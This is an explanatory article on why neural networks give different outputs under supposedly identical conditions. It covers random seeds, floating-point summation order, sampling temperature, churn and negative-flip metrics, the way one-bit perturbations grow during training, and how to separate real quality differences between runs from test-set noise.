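# How Irrelevant Details Change the Output of Deployed Neural Networks, and How to Assess the Risk

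## What changes when nothing important has changed

In machine learning, irreproducibility is a system's tendency to give different results under conditions that its builders regard as the same. Two neural networks trained the same way on the same data can disagree about individual cases, and a single trained network can answer the same request differently at different times. The causes are details that seem irrelevant to the question, such as a random number drawn at the start of training or the order in which a chip adds numbers.

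### Networks, training and seeds

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Software first turns the input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network combines these with its own numbers, called weights, layer after layer, and outputs a prediction. The largest networks have many billions of weights.

Training begins with random weights. A program then runs examples through the network in small batches, measures the error, and after each batch moves the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce it. To test the trained network, engineers run it on examples that were not used in training, called the held-out test set. The share it gets right is its accuracy.

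Chance enters training in at least two places: the starting weights and the order of the examples. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Everything else that defines the training (the network's architecture, the data, the settings) makes up the training recipe, and a run is one complete training by a recipe. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for a widely used software library, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions or platforms. Even with the same seed, results may also differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large networks run.

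Two training runs with different seeds often reach nearly the same accuracy but give different answers on some individual cases. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (Snapp and Shamir, 2021) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and becomes less accurate on new cases. Because accuracy does not suffer here, the problem is easy to miss. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) observes that engineers often treat models with about the same held-out score as equivalent, even when the training procedure leaves other behaviour undetermined, a condition called underspecification.

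### Tokens and temperature

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature, T, governs the pick. The software divides each score s by T before the conversion:

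probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of T = 1. The same scores give 88% and 12% at T = 0.2, and 55% and 45% at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. On some recent models, customers can no longer choose the temperature at all. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for a non-default one, according to LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many companies' models. Some providers offer a different control. Cohere, another model developer, lets customers attach a seed to each request so that repeated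 requests return the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. This sampling seed affects only how a finished model picks tokens and is unrelated to the seed used in training.

### Why the order of addition matters

Always picking the top-scoring token gives the same text only if the scores are the same every time, and computer arithmetic does not guarantee that. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which uses a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the consequence with a toy format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

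In school arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it does:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the upper line, the computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 but can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1, so subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In the lower line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. The order of addition can also change less extreme sums, but by smaller amounts. Thinking Machines added the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

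A neural network adds up long lists of products at every layer. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then combines the parts. How it splits the sum depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A server whose results do not depend on the other requests has batch invariance. The number format also matters. Many networks run on 16-bit numbers, which hold only two to four significant decimal digits, so the three-digit toy is closer to practice than it may seem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) compared hardware, software and precision settings and judged floating-point precision critical to whether a language model's output repeats.

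Most of these discrepancies are harmless, because a change in the last digit of a score rarely alters which answer scores highest. They matter when two answers are nearly tied, and in training, where each rounded result feeds into the next adjustment of the weights. Snapp and Shamir trained pairs of models from identical starting weights and let only the order of work within each small batch vary. The differences caused by rounding were negligible for simple linear models but not for deep networks.

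### Three situations that look alike

*Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) describes someone who searches for jobs, sees two attractive openings, follows up on one and leaves the other for later. When they repeat the search, the list is different and the second job is missing. Several different events at the company could cause this. The user can't tell which one did, but an engineer has to find out because the remedies differ.

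The engineer may have retrained the model with the same recipe but a different seed. This is the cleanest experiment, because any disagreement between the two models beyond the effects of hardware and rounding comes from the seed. Measuring that disagreement gives the same-recipe baseline, which is how much disagreement to expect when nobody has changed anything on purpose.

More often the company has replaced the deployed model with a new version. The data, architecture and settings may all have changed, and the seed's effect is mixed in with theirs. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared two generations of language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, always taking the top-scoring token. The newer model was about four percentage points more accurate on average across their tasks. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth,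 it chose the howler monkey, while the older model chose the blue whale, the test's correct answer.

If the same weights give different outputs for the same request, the difference must come from serving, the work of running a trained model to answer users. Either the system picked tokens at random, or the hardware grouped the numbers in a sum differently. Retraining the model would not fix this.

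The inputs discussed here are ordinary ones from ordinary users, not ones an attacker designed to make a network fail. An update can cause new mistakes on normal inputs and also weaken a network's resistance to hostile ones, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats these as two distinct kinds of regression. Predictions should also change when the world does. Shamir and Lin note that current trends affect which advertisements people click, so a model with fresh data ought to change some of its predictions. They object to a substantial shift after only a small amount of new data. Justified and unjustified changes are hard to separate in a live recommendation system, because the items a model shows users become training examples for its successor, and two models that begin with slightly different recommendations gradually acquire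 different data.

### Counting the differences

In a hypothetical example, an old model and a new one each answer 9,400 of 10,000 test cases correctly, an accuracy of 94%. Each makes 600 errors, 400 of them on cases the other also gets wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,200 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 200 | 400 |

So 200 right answers become wrong and 200 wrong ones become right. Accuracy records only the balance of the two, which is zero.

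The disagreement rate ignores the question of who is right:

disagreement rate = (number of inputs on which the two models give different answers) / (number of inputs)

If every case is a yes-or-no question, the rate here is 400 / 10,000, or 4%. With more than two possible answers it can reach 8%, since the models may be wrong in different ways on the 400 cases that both miss. Churn is the same quantity when one model is in service and the other is its replacement:

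churn = (number of inputs on which the replacement's answer differs from the deployed model's) / (number of inputs)

Terminology varies between papers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) also applies "churn" to two runs of the same training recipe. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) calls the average disagreement rate over pairs of models "Hamming prediction difference".

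Bhojanapalli and colleagues also prove that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because two models can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. If each model is wrong on 6% of inputs, churn can be anywhere from zero, when they give identical answers, mistakes included, to 12%. The only way to learn the actual figure is to run both models on the same inputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a company can measure churn on live traffic. With free text, someone must first decide what counts as the same answer, since two replies can differ in every sentence and agree in substance.

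A negative flip is an input that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. Counting these does require the correct answers, and researchers divide the count by two different totals. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all cases:

negative flip rate (all cases) = (old right and new wrong) / (all cases) = 200 / 10,000 = 2.00%

Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old model got right:

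negative flip rate (old-right cases) = (old right and new wrong) / (old right) = 200 / 9,400 = 2.13%

The all-cases rate equals the old-right rate multiplied by the old model's accuracy, so the two are nearly equal when the old model is good and differ more when it is poor. A figure quoted without its denominator is hard to compare with any other. The all-cases rate is useful for estimating how many requests a change will spoil. The old-right rate is closer to the user's experience, because it measures how likely it is that something that used to work has stopped working. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses a compatibility score equal to 1 minus the old-right rate. In one of its simulated updates, training on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved a model for predicting deaths in hospital, but the score was only 0.40, meaning that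 the new model erred on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. This is an extreme case because the old model had so little training.

A rate of 2% matters in practice when a service handles many requests. If a service switches from one of the two invented models to the other and handles 50 million requests a day that resemble the test cases, the switch turns a million answers a day from right to wrong. Another million go from wrong to right, so the accuracy on the company's dashboard stays at 94%.

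The invented figures are close to measured ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a standard image network ten times in the same way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Average accuracy was 93.97%, and two runs disagreed on an average of 5.72% of the test images. Of the images that one run classified correctly, another got 2.62% wrong, or 2.46% of all images. If the two runs are equally accurate, about as many images must flip the other way. In the remaining disagreements, roughly 0.8% of all images, both runs were wrong but chose different categories. Half the disagreement rate can therefore overstate the negative flip rate. Yan and colleagues use half the disagreement rate for two runs of a larger network that were both right on 78.3% of images and differed on 10.4%, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Halving is correct if the 10.4% counts only images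 that exactly one of the two runs got right.

Some services use the model's probability itself, and then counting changed answers misses most of what happens. An advertising system predicts how likely a user is to click each advertisement and feeds that number into an auction. Two models that put the chance at 2.0% and 2.4% agree that a click is unlikely, so their disagreement rate on the question "will this user click?" is zero, but the auction may have a different winner. Shamir and Lin measure such cases by the relative prediction difference, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predictions:

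relative prediction difference = |p₁ − p₂| / ((p₁ + p₂) / 2)

The two models' predictions of 2.0% and 2.4% for the same advertisement differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is about 18% of their average, 2.2%. Shamir and Lin average this relative difference over all examples to get one figure for a pair of models. They found a figure of 17% for models that were supposed to be the same in one of Google's advertising systems, and 20% in another production system.

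## How a tiny difference in training grows into a different model

Two training runs with the same setup can diverge because training involves randomness. Some of it is deliberate, because it helps the network learn. The rest is a side effect of software built for speed, and setting the random seed does not control it.

### Where the differences enter

Developers deliberately randomize both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Units with identical starting weights would receive identical corrections and keep computing the same thing. The software usually reshuffles the examples for every epoch, which is one full pass through the data, and each new order produces a different sequence of weight updates.

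Many recipes also use data augmentation, in which the software crops, mirrors or otherwise distorts each picture at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same version twice. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step, to keep the network from depending on a few of them.

Seeds control all of this if the engineer sets every one. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, fixed four: two in Python, one in its numerical library and one in the training library. Engineers can easily miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which tests a design for models that handle both images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore used the examples in the same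 order, and the published error bars don't include variation from data order.

No seed reaches the low-level operations, the routines that do the actual arithmetic on the chip. Pham and colleagues describe three ways in which these change from run to run:

- Several processes prepare the training data in parallel, and whichever finishes first delivers first. The order of the data can then change even though the shuffling seed is fixed.
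- The library times several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keeps the fastest. A different winner may round its results differently.
- When many parts of a GPU add to the same number in memory, the chip handles the additions in whatever order they arrive, and the order affects the rounding.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of GPU routines, and found that its varying order of operations changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test. Engineers can switch this variation off, but they can't use a seed to reproduce a particular pattern of it. Training on many machines can add more variation. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which sets out standard tests of training speed, large jobs may let machines send in their corrections without waiting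 for each other, which changes the order in which the corrections are added. In one of the benchmark's tests, a program that learns the board game Go took a considerably different number of epochs to reach its target from run to run, even with a fixed seed.

### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness in training contributes to differences between networks. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, to an accuracy of about 90%. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed, and then compared the networks in pairs.

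| What varied | How an engineer can fix it | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Seed | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | Seed | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | Seed | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN operations | On/off switch | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | Seeds and switch | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | (deliberate change) | 0.21 | 10.6% |

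Rounding differences inside a software library made the networks' predictions differ about as much as new starting weights did. In a separate test, Summers and Dinneen varied a version of dropout together with another random operation in a small language model. Two such models differed on 17.3% of predictions, whether only those operations varied or only the starting weights did.

The table's last row comes from an attempt to find the smallest change that would still have the full effect. Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed it to the next number the computer can represent. A typical change turns −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. Everything else in the two runs was identical.

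After one epoch, the changed and unchanged networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points (25.74% and 25.56%). The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three (41.27% and 30.85%). At the end of training, the original network scored 90.0% and the changed one 90.12%, a smaller gap than the ordinary spread between runs. But networks that differed by one bit at the start ended up disagreeing on about one test image in ten, which final accuracy alone does not show.

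### Why the gap grows

A little calculus shows how this can happen. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the network's error. Take a network with a single weight w. Each training step computes

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If two copies of the network have weights that differ by a small amount d, then after one step the difference is approximately

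new d = (1 − ηh) × d

where h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as w changes. In a bowl-shaped valley h is positive, and with a moderate learning rate the factor lies between 0 and 1, so the two copies draw together. On top of a ridge h is negative and the factor is greater than 1, so they move apart. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the difference grows by 10% a step. After 200 steps it is about 190 million times as large, enough to turn 0.0000000005 into roughly 0.1. A very steep valley can also separate the copies. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side.

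A linear model has no hidden layers, and with the usual loss for classification its error surface is a single bowl without ridges. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, the models stayed close to each other throughout training and gave the same answer on every test image. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the disagreement rate to 23.4%.

Linear models aren't perfectly repeatable either. Pairs of them disagreed on 5.5% of images when data order and the other sources of variation were allowed to vary. Snapp and Shamir suggest this happens because training stops before the models reach the minimum of the loss, and different data orders leave them at different points short of it. More training examples reduce this kind of difference. But a deep network's loss has many low points that are about equally good on average and give different predictions on individual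 cases, and more data doesn't remove the differences between them.

Training may magnify any difference, almost regardless of its original size, until it reaches some natural limit. That would explain why the rows of the table are nearly equal. The result held for most of the other networks that Summers and Dinneen tried. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a one-bit change gave 20.6% disagreement and all sources together gave 20.7%. The result also held across widths. Versions of the 14-layer network with an eighth of the usual width disagreed on 38.0% of images after a one-bit change and 40.8% with all sources varying, while at eight times the usual width both figures were 3.8%. Summers and Dinneen caution that wider networks are also more accurate, so width itself may not explain the lower disagreement.

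The exceptions included handwritten digits, an easy task on which the network is right 99% of the time. There, a one-bit change produced only 0.30% disagreement, against 0.56% for all sources combined. A one-bit change also had about half the full effect in a network with one convolutional hidden layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture.

### Identical seeds on real machines

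Hardware introduces tiny differences into ordinary training, even when nobody changes a bit on purpose. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained with only the deliberate randomness, with only the noise from hardware and libraries, and with both. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was 14.89% with deliberate randomness alone and 14.68% with hardware and library noise alone. With both, it was about the same or slightly higher. An engineer who fixes every seed but leaves the low-level operations alone may therefore remove almost none of the disagreement.

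The amount of noise depended on the chip. Among the GPUs that Zhuang and colleagues compared, hardware and library noise caused the largest differences on NVIDIA's V100. The V100 also had the most processing cores (5,120, against 3,584 and 3,072 for two others), and the researchers suggest that splitting the work among more cores may be the reason. Google's TPU, which is designed to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, added no noise of its own.

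Even on the TPU, the order of the data affected the rounding. In one test, Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and shuffled them within it. Every step used all the images, so their order would have made no difference in exact arithmetic, but the resulting networks made different predictions.

Pham and colleagues carried out 2,304 training runs with six image networks, in groups of 16 that used the same recipe on the same machine. The most striking case was LeNet5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. In one group, 12 runs worked, and the best reached 99.0% accuracy. The other four finished at 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%, about as good as guessing among ten digits. Pham and colleagues attribute the failures to unlucky starting weights, and none of the LeNet5 runs with fixed seeds failed. Such a collapse in accuracy is easy to detect, unlike disagreements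 between two good networks.

Fixed seeds didn't make the larger networks repeatable. Sixteen runs of WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million weights, ranged in accuracy from 77.3% to 80.2% with every seed the same, about the same range as with free seeds. On pictures of camels, accuracy ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, but the test set had only 21 camels, so this means 8 right in one run and 19 in another. In the small digit networks, hardware noise alone caused less variation than changing the seeds did. The accuracy of LeNet1, the smallest of them, varied by at most 0.1 points with fixed seeds, compared with 10.8 points with free seeds.

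In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of the 901 researchers and practitioners who responded did not know, or were not sure, that the underlying software could make training runs with identical seeds differ.

### Copying a network and nudging one copy

These experiments show that small differences grow, but not when. To find out, researchers copy a partly trained network and let the copies go their separate ways. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) did this by giving the two copies different data orders and augmentations for the rest of training. That keeps adding new differences, so it can't isolate the effect of a nudge at one particular moment. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the continuing noise. Their procedure has five steps:

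1. Choose the starting weights, either random ones or those of an already trained network.
2. Train the network up to a chosen moment.
3. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

As a check, they confirmed that two copies with no perturbation finish exactly identical.

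Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. One imitates an extra training step on a random batch, so it points in a direction that training might well have taken. The other adds random noise to all the weights. They scaled both relative to the size of the network's initial weights, so a magnitude of 0.01 means about 1% of that size.

Their main measure of difference is the loss barrier. Two sets of weights, A and B, mark two points on the surface of the loss, and it is possible to walk in a straight line from one to the other by mixing them in changing proportions. If both points lie in the same valley, the loss stays low all the way. If a ridge separates them, it rises in between. With α as the share of A in the mixture:

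barrier = largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of [loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − α × loss(A) − (1 − α) × loss(B)]

For example, if A and B each have a loss of 0.13 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.03, the barrier is 0.9. Kwok and colleagues computed the loss at 11 evenly spaced points along the line.

Two networks can compute the same thing and still have a barrier between them, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not what the network computes. To check for this, Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to rearrange the units of one copy to match the other as closely as it could, but this did not lower the barrier. They think a better matching method is unlikely to lower it either. A comparison of the networks' internal activity also suggested real differences in what the networks had learned.

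For a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a 0.01% perturbation at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. Even changing a single weight by much less than hardware noise was enough. After just 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps, or about a third of the first epoch), the same perturbations had much less effect. Halfway through, only a 10% perturbation produced any barrier. A longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually) made the networks more stable, as did a wider and shallower design, but the two together still did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start.

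Kwok and colleagues also tracked the distance between the two copies' weights during training. If the growth factor were constant, as in the one-weight example above, the distance would have grown exponentially. It did not, so the formula helps explain why copies separate but does not predict how fast.

### Starting from a trained network

Most companies that adapt a large model start with a pre-trained network, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own task. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning far more stable than training from scratch, which starts from random weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of photographs, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a point late in the CIFAR-100 training, perturbations of up to 1% left a barrier of 0.00.

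The likely reason is that a pre-trained network has already been through the sensitive early phase, and its weights hold organised patterns instead of random values. Fine-tuning from a copy of the network saved 0.24% of the way through pre-training was nearly as unstable as ordinary training, which supports this explanation.

In several cases, more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model MultiBERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the copy with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. Later checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, were also less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. One image model had barriers about ten times as large with an extra round of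 training on ImageNet as without it.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that a network can fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. They also averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs. Still, the exceptions show that a pre-trained starting point doesn't guarantee stable fine-tuning, so a team that relies on such stability should measure it on its own model and task.

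### Is only the beginning sensitive?

Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity drop sharply after 0.5% of training, but earlier results from Summers and Dinneen suggest that it lasts much longer. They trained networks identically for a number of epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary. Even when the first 50 of 500 epochs (10% of training) were identical, the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as usual, and it fell only gradually as they delayed the randomness further.

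Part of the explanation is that the experiments disturb training differently. Kwok and colleagues disturb the network once, while in the delayed-onset test the randomness continues for the remaining 450 epochs, or tens of thousands of slightly different steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also used continuing randomness, and according to *Model Merging* (2026), a review of this research, standard image networks still became stable early by the barrier measure.

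The measures also differ. Two networks with a barrier of zero between them are in the same valley but may still give different answers, and Kwok and colleagues note that the internal activity of such pairs still differs. A network may settle into a valley early, while its exact position there, and therefore its answers to borderline cases, remain undetermined for much longer. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) is consistent with this. It compares predictions directly after "poking" a network once during training, and reports that the earlier the poke, the more the predictions end up disagreeing with those of the undisturbed network. The delayed-onset result is more relevant to a team that cares about individual answers. Giving two runs an identical start is unlikely to make their answers agree.

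For language models, the sensitive period may come later still. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They perturbed it at different steps, then continued training the perturbed and unperturbed copies on the same data. A weight perturbation of magnitude 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 changed the top-scoring token in 35.7% of predictions only 200 steps later, though the average loss hardly changed. When both copies generated text by always taking the top token, 0.8% of their outputs were identical. After perturbations at step 4,000, only 1 to 1.5% of top tokens differed even 1,000 steps later, compared with about 27% for the sensitive checkpoint.

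Liu and colleagues also show that a difference can hide outside the weights. They used AdamW, a common training method that keeps a running memory of past slopes. Leaving out some corrections, it works like this for each weight, where g is the current slope:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m stores the recent direction of the slopes and v their recent size, β₁ and β₂ set how long past slopes continue to influence m and v, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A changed weight changes g, which enters both m and v and so affects many later steps. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only m or only v, the copies separated about as much as when they perturbed the weights. So two checkpoints with identical weights can still develop into different models if their saved values of m or v differ.

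The finding about mid-training varied across the three seeds. The most sensitive moment ranged from step 1,500 to step 3,500, and in one seed the effect was only about a quarter as strong. In OLMo-1B, the larger model, similar perturbations changed about 2.3% of top tokens. The sensitive period may largely be the period when training takes big steps, which would be a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates had separated after 200 steps, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. The insensitive checkpoints all came late in training.

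### Which source matters most?

In the experiments of Summers and Dinneen, no source stood out. Other studies have ranked them, and the rankings disagree.

Much of the disagreement is probably noise, because a standard deviation from a few runs is itself very uncertain. For n runs with roughly bell-shaped results, its relative error is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

which is 35% for 5 runs and 7% for 100. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per condition for a language model with 300 million weights. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 with only the starting weights and 0.0072 with only the data order. These figures are too close to rank with so few runs, but they do agree with the idea that one source is enough to produce nearly all the variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025)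 found the two equally influential for accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tracks how much different kinds of text contribute to a language model's learning, suggests that data order may matter somewhat more.

The length of training explains some of the remaining differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* compares short and long training on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 runs for each condition, varying the starting weights, data order and augmentation separately and together. After one epoch, varying any one of these gave 25 to 40% less variation in the results than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying any one gave as much as varying all three. It therefore makes sense to ask which source is largest in a short run, where their effects still add up, but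 in a long run each has time to produce the full variation by itself.

The result that fits least well comes from image generators. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred of them and scored each by FID, a measure of how closely the statistics of 50,000 generated images match those of real ones. This kind of training has an extra source of randomness, because the software adds fresh noise to the images at every step and the network learns from the noisy versions. The standard deviation of the score between runs was:

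- 0.438 when everything varied
- 0.336 when only the added noise varied
- 0.294 when only the starting weights varied
- 0.221 when only the data order varied
- 0.047 when all seeds were the same and only the hardware differed

If the three seeded sources were independent, they would combine to √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) = 0.50, more than the measured 0.438. So their effects overlap, but less completely than in the long CIFAR-10 runs. Data order also produced a distinct pattern, in which most runs scored nearly the same and a few were clearly worse.

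The last figure in the list conflicts with the image-classifier results, where hardware noise alone had the full effect. In the 24 same-seed runs of Dufour and colleagues, hardware noise made the weights differ, typically by 5 to 6% of their size, but the scores barely changed. FID could miss differences between individual images because it describes a whole set, but this can't fully explain the contrast. Summers and Dinneen found the full effect in average accuracy too, which also summarizes many cases. Fixing the seeds removed most of the variation in the overall score for two kinds of model, the one Dufour and colleagues tested and the small digit networks of Pham and colleagues. It is hard to predict from the training recipe whether it will do so for another model, but a few runs with the same seed will show it.

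## Equal average accuracy, different individual answers

Two runs that disagree on one image in ten can still have nearly the same overall quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan found that training many copies of a standard image network and keeping the best gains almost nothing, because most of the variation in accuracy between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. This is reassuring for a company that cares about average accuracy, but less so for a person whose own answer depends on the seed.

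### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in their seeds. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Some runs exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

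To test whether these seeds really produce better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. A better network should do well on both. After short training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this correlation had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

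So an engineer who trains many copies and keeps the one with the highest test score is mostly selecting for luck, and that score will overstate how well the network does on new images.

### Subtracting the luck

The test images are a sample from a much larger population of possible images, called the test distribution, and users care about accuracy on the whole population. Two runs can be equally accurate on the test distribution and still score differently on a particular sample of 10,000 images, because each run gets different difficult images right.

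Jordan estimates how much of the variation this explains by assuming that errors are independent, so that a run that gets one image right is no more or less likely to get another right. After 64 epochs, 36.2% of runs got image 776 of the CIFAR-10 test set right, and 60.7% got image 796 right. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, close enough for chance to explain the difference. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

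Now let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. A single image's error is either 0 or 1, and its variance across runs is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). With n images and independent errors, the variance of the test score is

noise variance = (1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

If some runs are better than others, they get many images right together, and the score varies by more than this. The excess gives an estimate of the real variation in quality:

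true variance ≈ (n / (n − 1)) × (variance of test accuracy − noise variance)

For the 64-epoch networks, test accuracy had a variance of 0.149² = 0.0222. Noise accounts for about 0.0211 of this, which leaves 0.0011, or a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The result was similar for 1,000 runs of a larger network on ImageNet, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the test images and an estimated 0.034 points on the underlying distribution.

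### Why runs disagree about as often as they are wrong

The estimator above needs many runs. When there are only two possible answers, the error rate alone gives a good approximation, because two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree about as often as each is wrong. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in image networks.

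This equality is surprising because the disagreement rate could be anything from zero to twice the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found it for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues expected much less disagreement between networks trained on the same examples, but the error rate was still only 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the error rate equals the rate of disagreement between runs, on average over runs, if the runs taken together are calibrated. Calibration means that among all the images that 30% of runs classify as cats, 30% really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and category. The correct answer then behaves like the answer of one more run, so a run is as likely to differ from the correct answer as from another run. Jiang and colleagues measured good calibration in their networks, but they do not explain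 why training produces it.

Jordan uses this result to predict how much accuracy will vary. For a yes-or-no question, the derivation goes like this:

1. On a given case, let q be the share of runs that answer yes. Two runs disagree if one says yes and the other no, which has probability 2q(1 − q).
2. Whichever answer is correct, the variance of a run's error on that case is q(1 − q), exactly half as much.
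3. Averaged over all cases, the variance is therefore half the disagreement rate. If the disagreement rate equals the error rate e, this is e/2.
4. Accuracy is an average over n cases. If errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by n.

variance of accuracy ≈ e / (2n)

With an error rate of 6% and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(0.06 / 20,000), or 0.17 percentage points. With 1,000 cases it is 0.55 points. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points even if neither is really better, and many reported improvements are smaller than that.

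A common textbook formula for the variance, e(1 − e)/n, gives 0.24 points for the test of 10,000 cases, which is too high. The formula does not account for all runs being tested on the same cases, some of which are easy for nearly every run. Jordan compared the two formulas on 511 two-way classification tasks made from CIFAR-10, and e/(2n) fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

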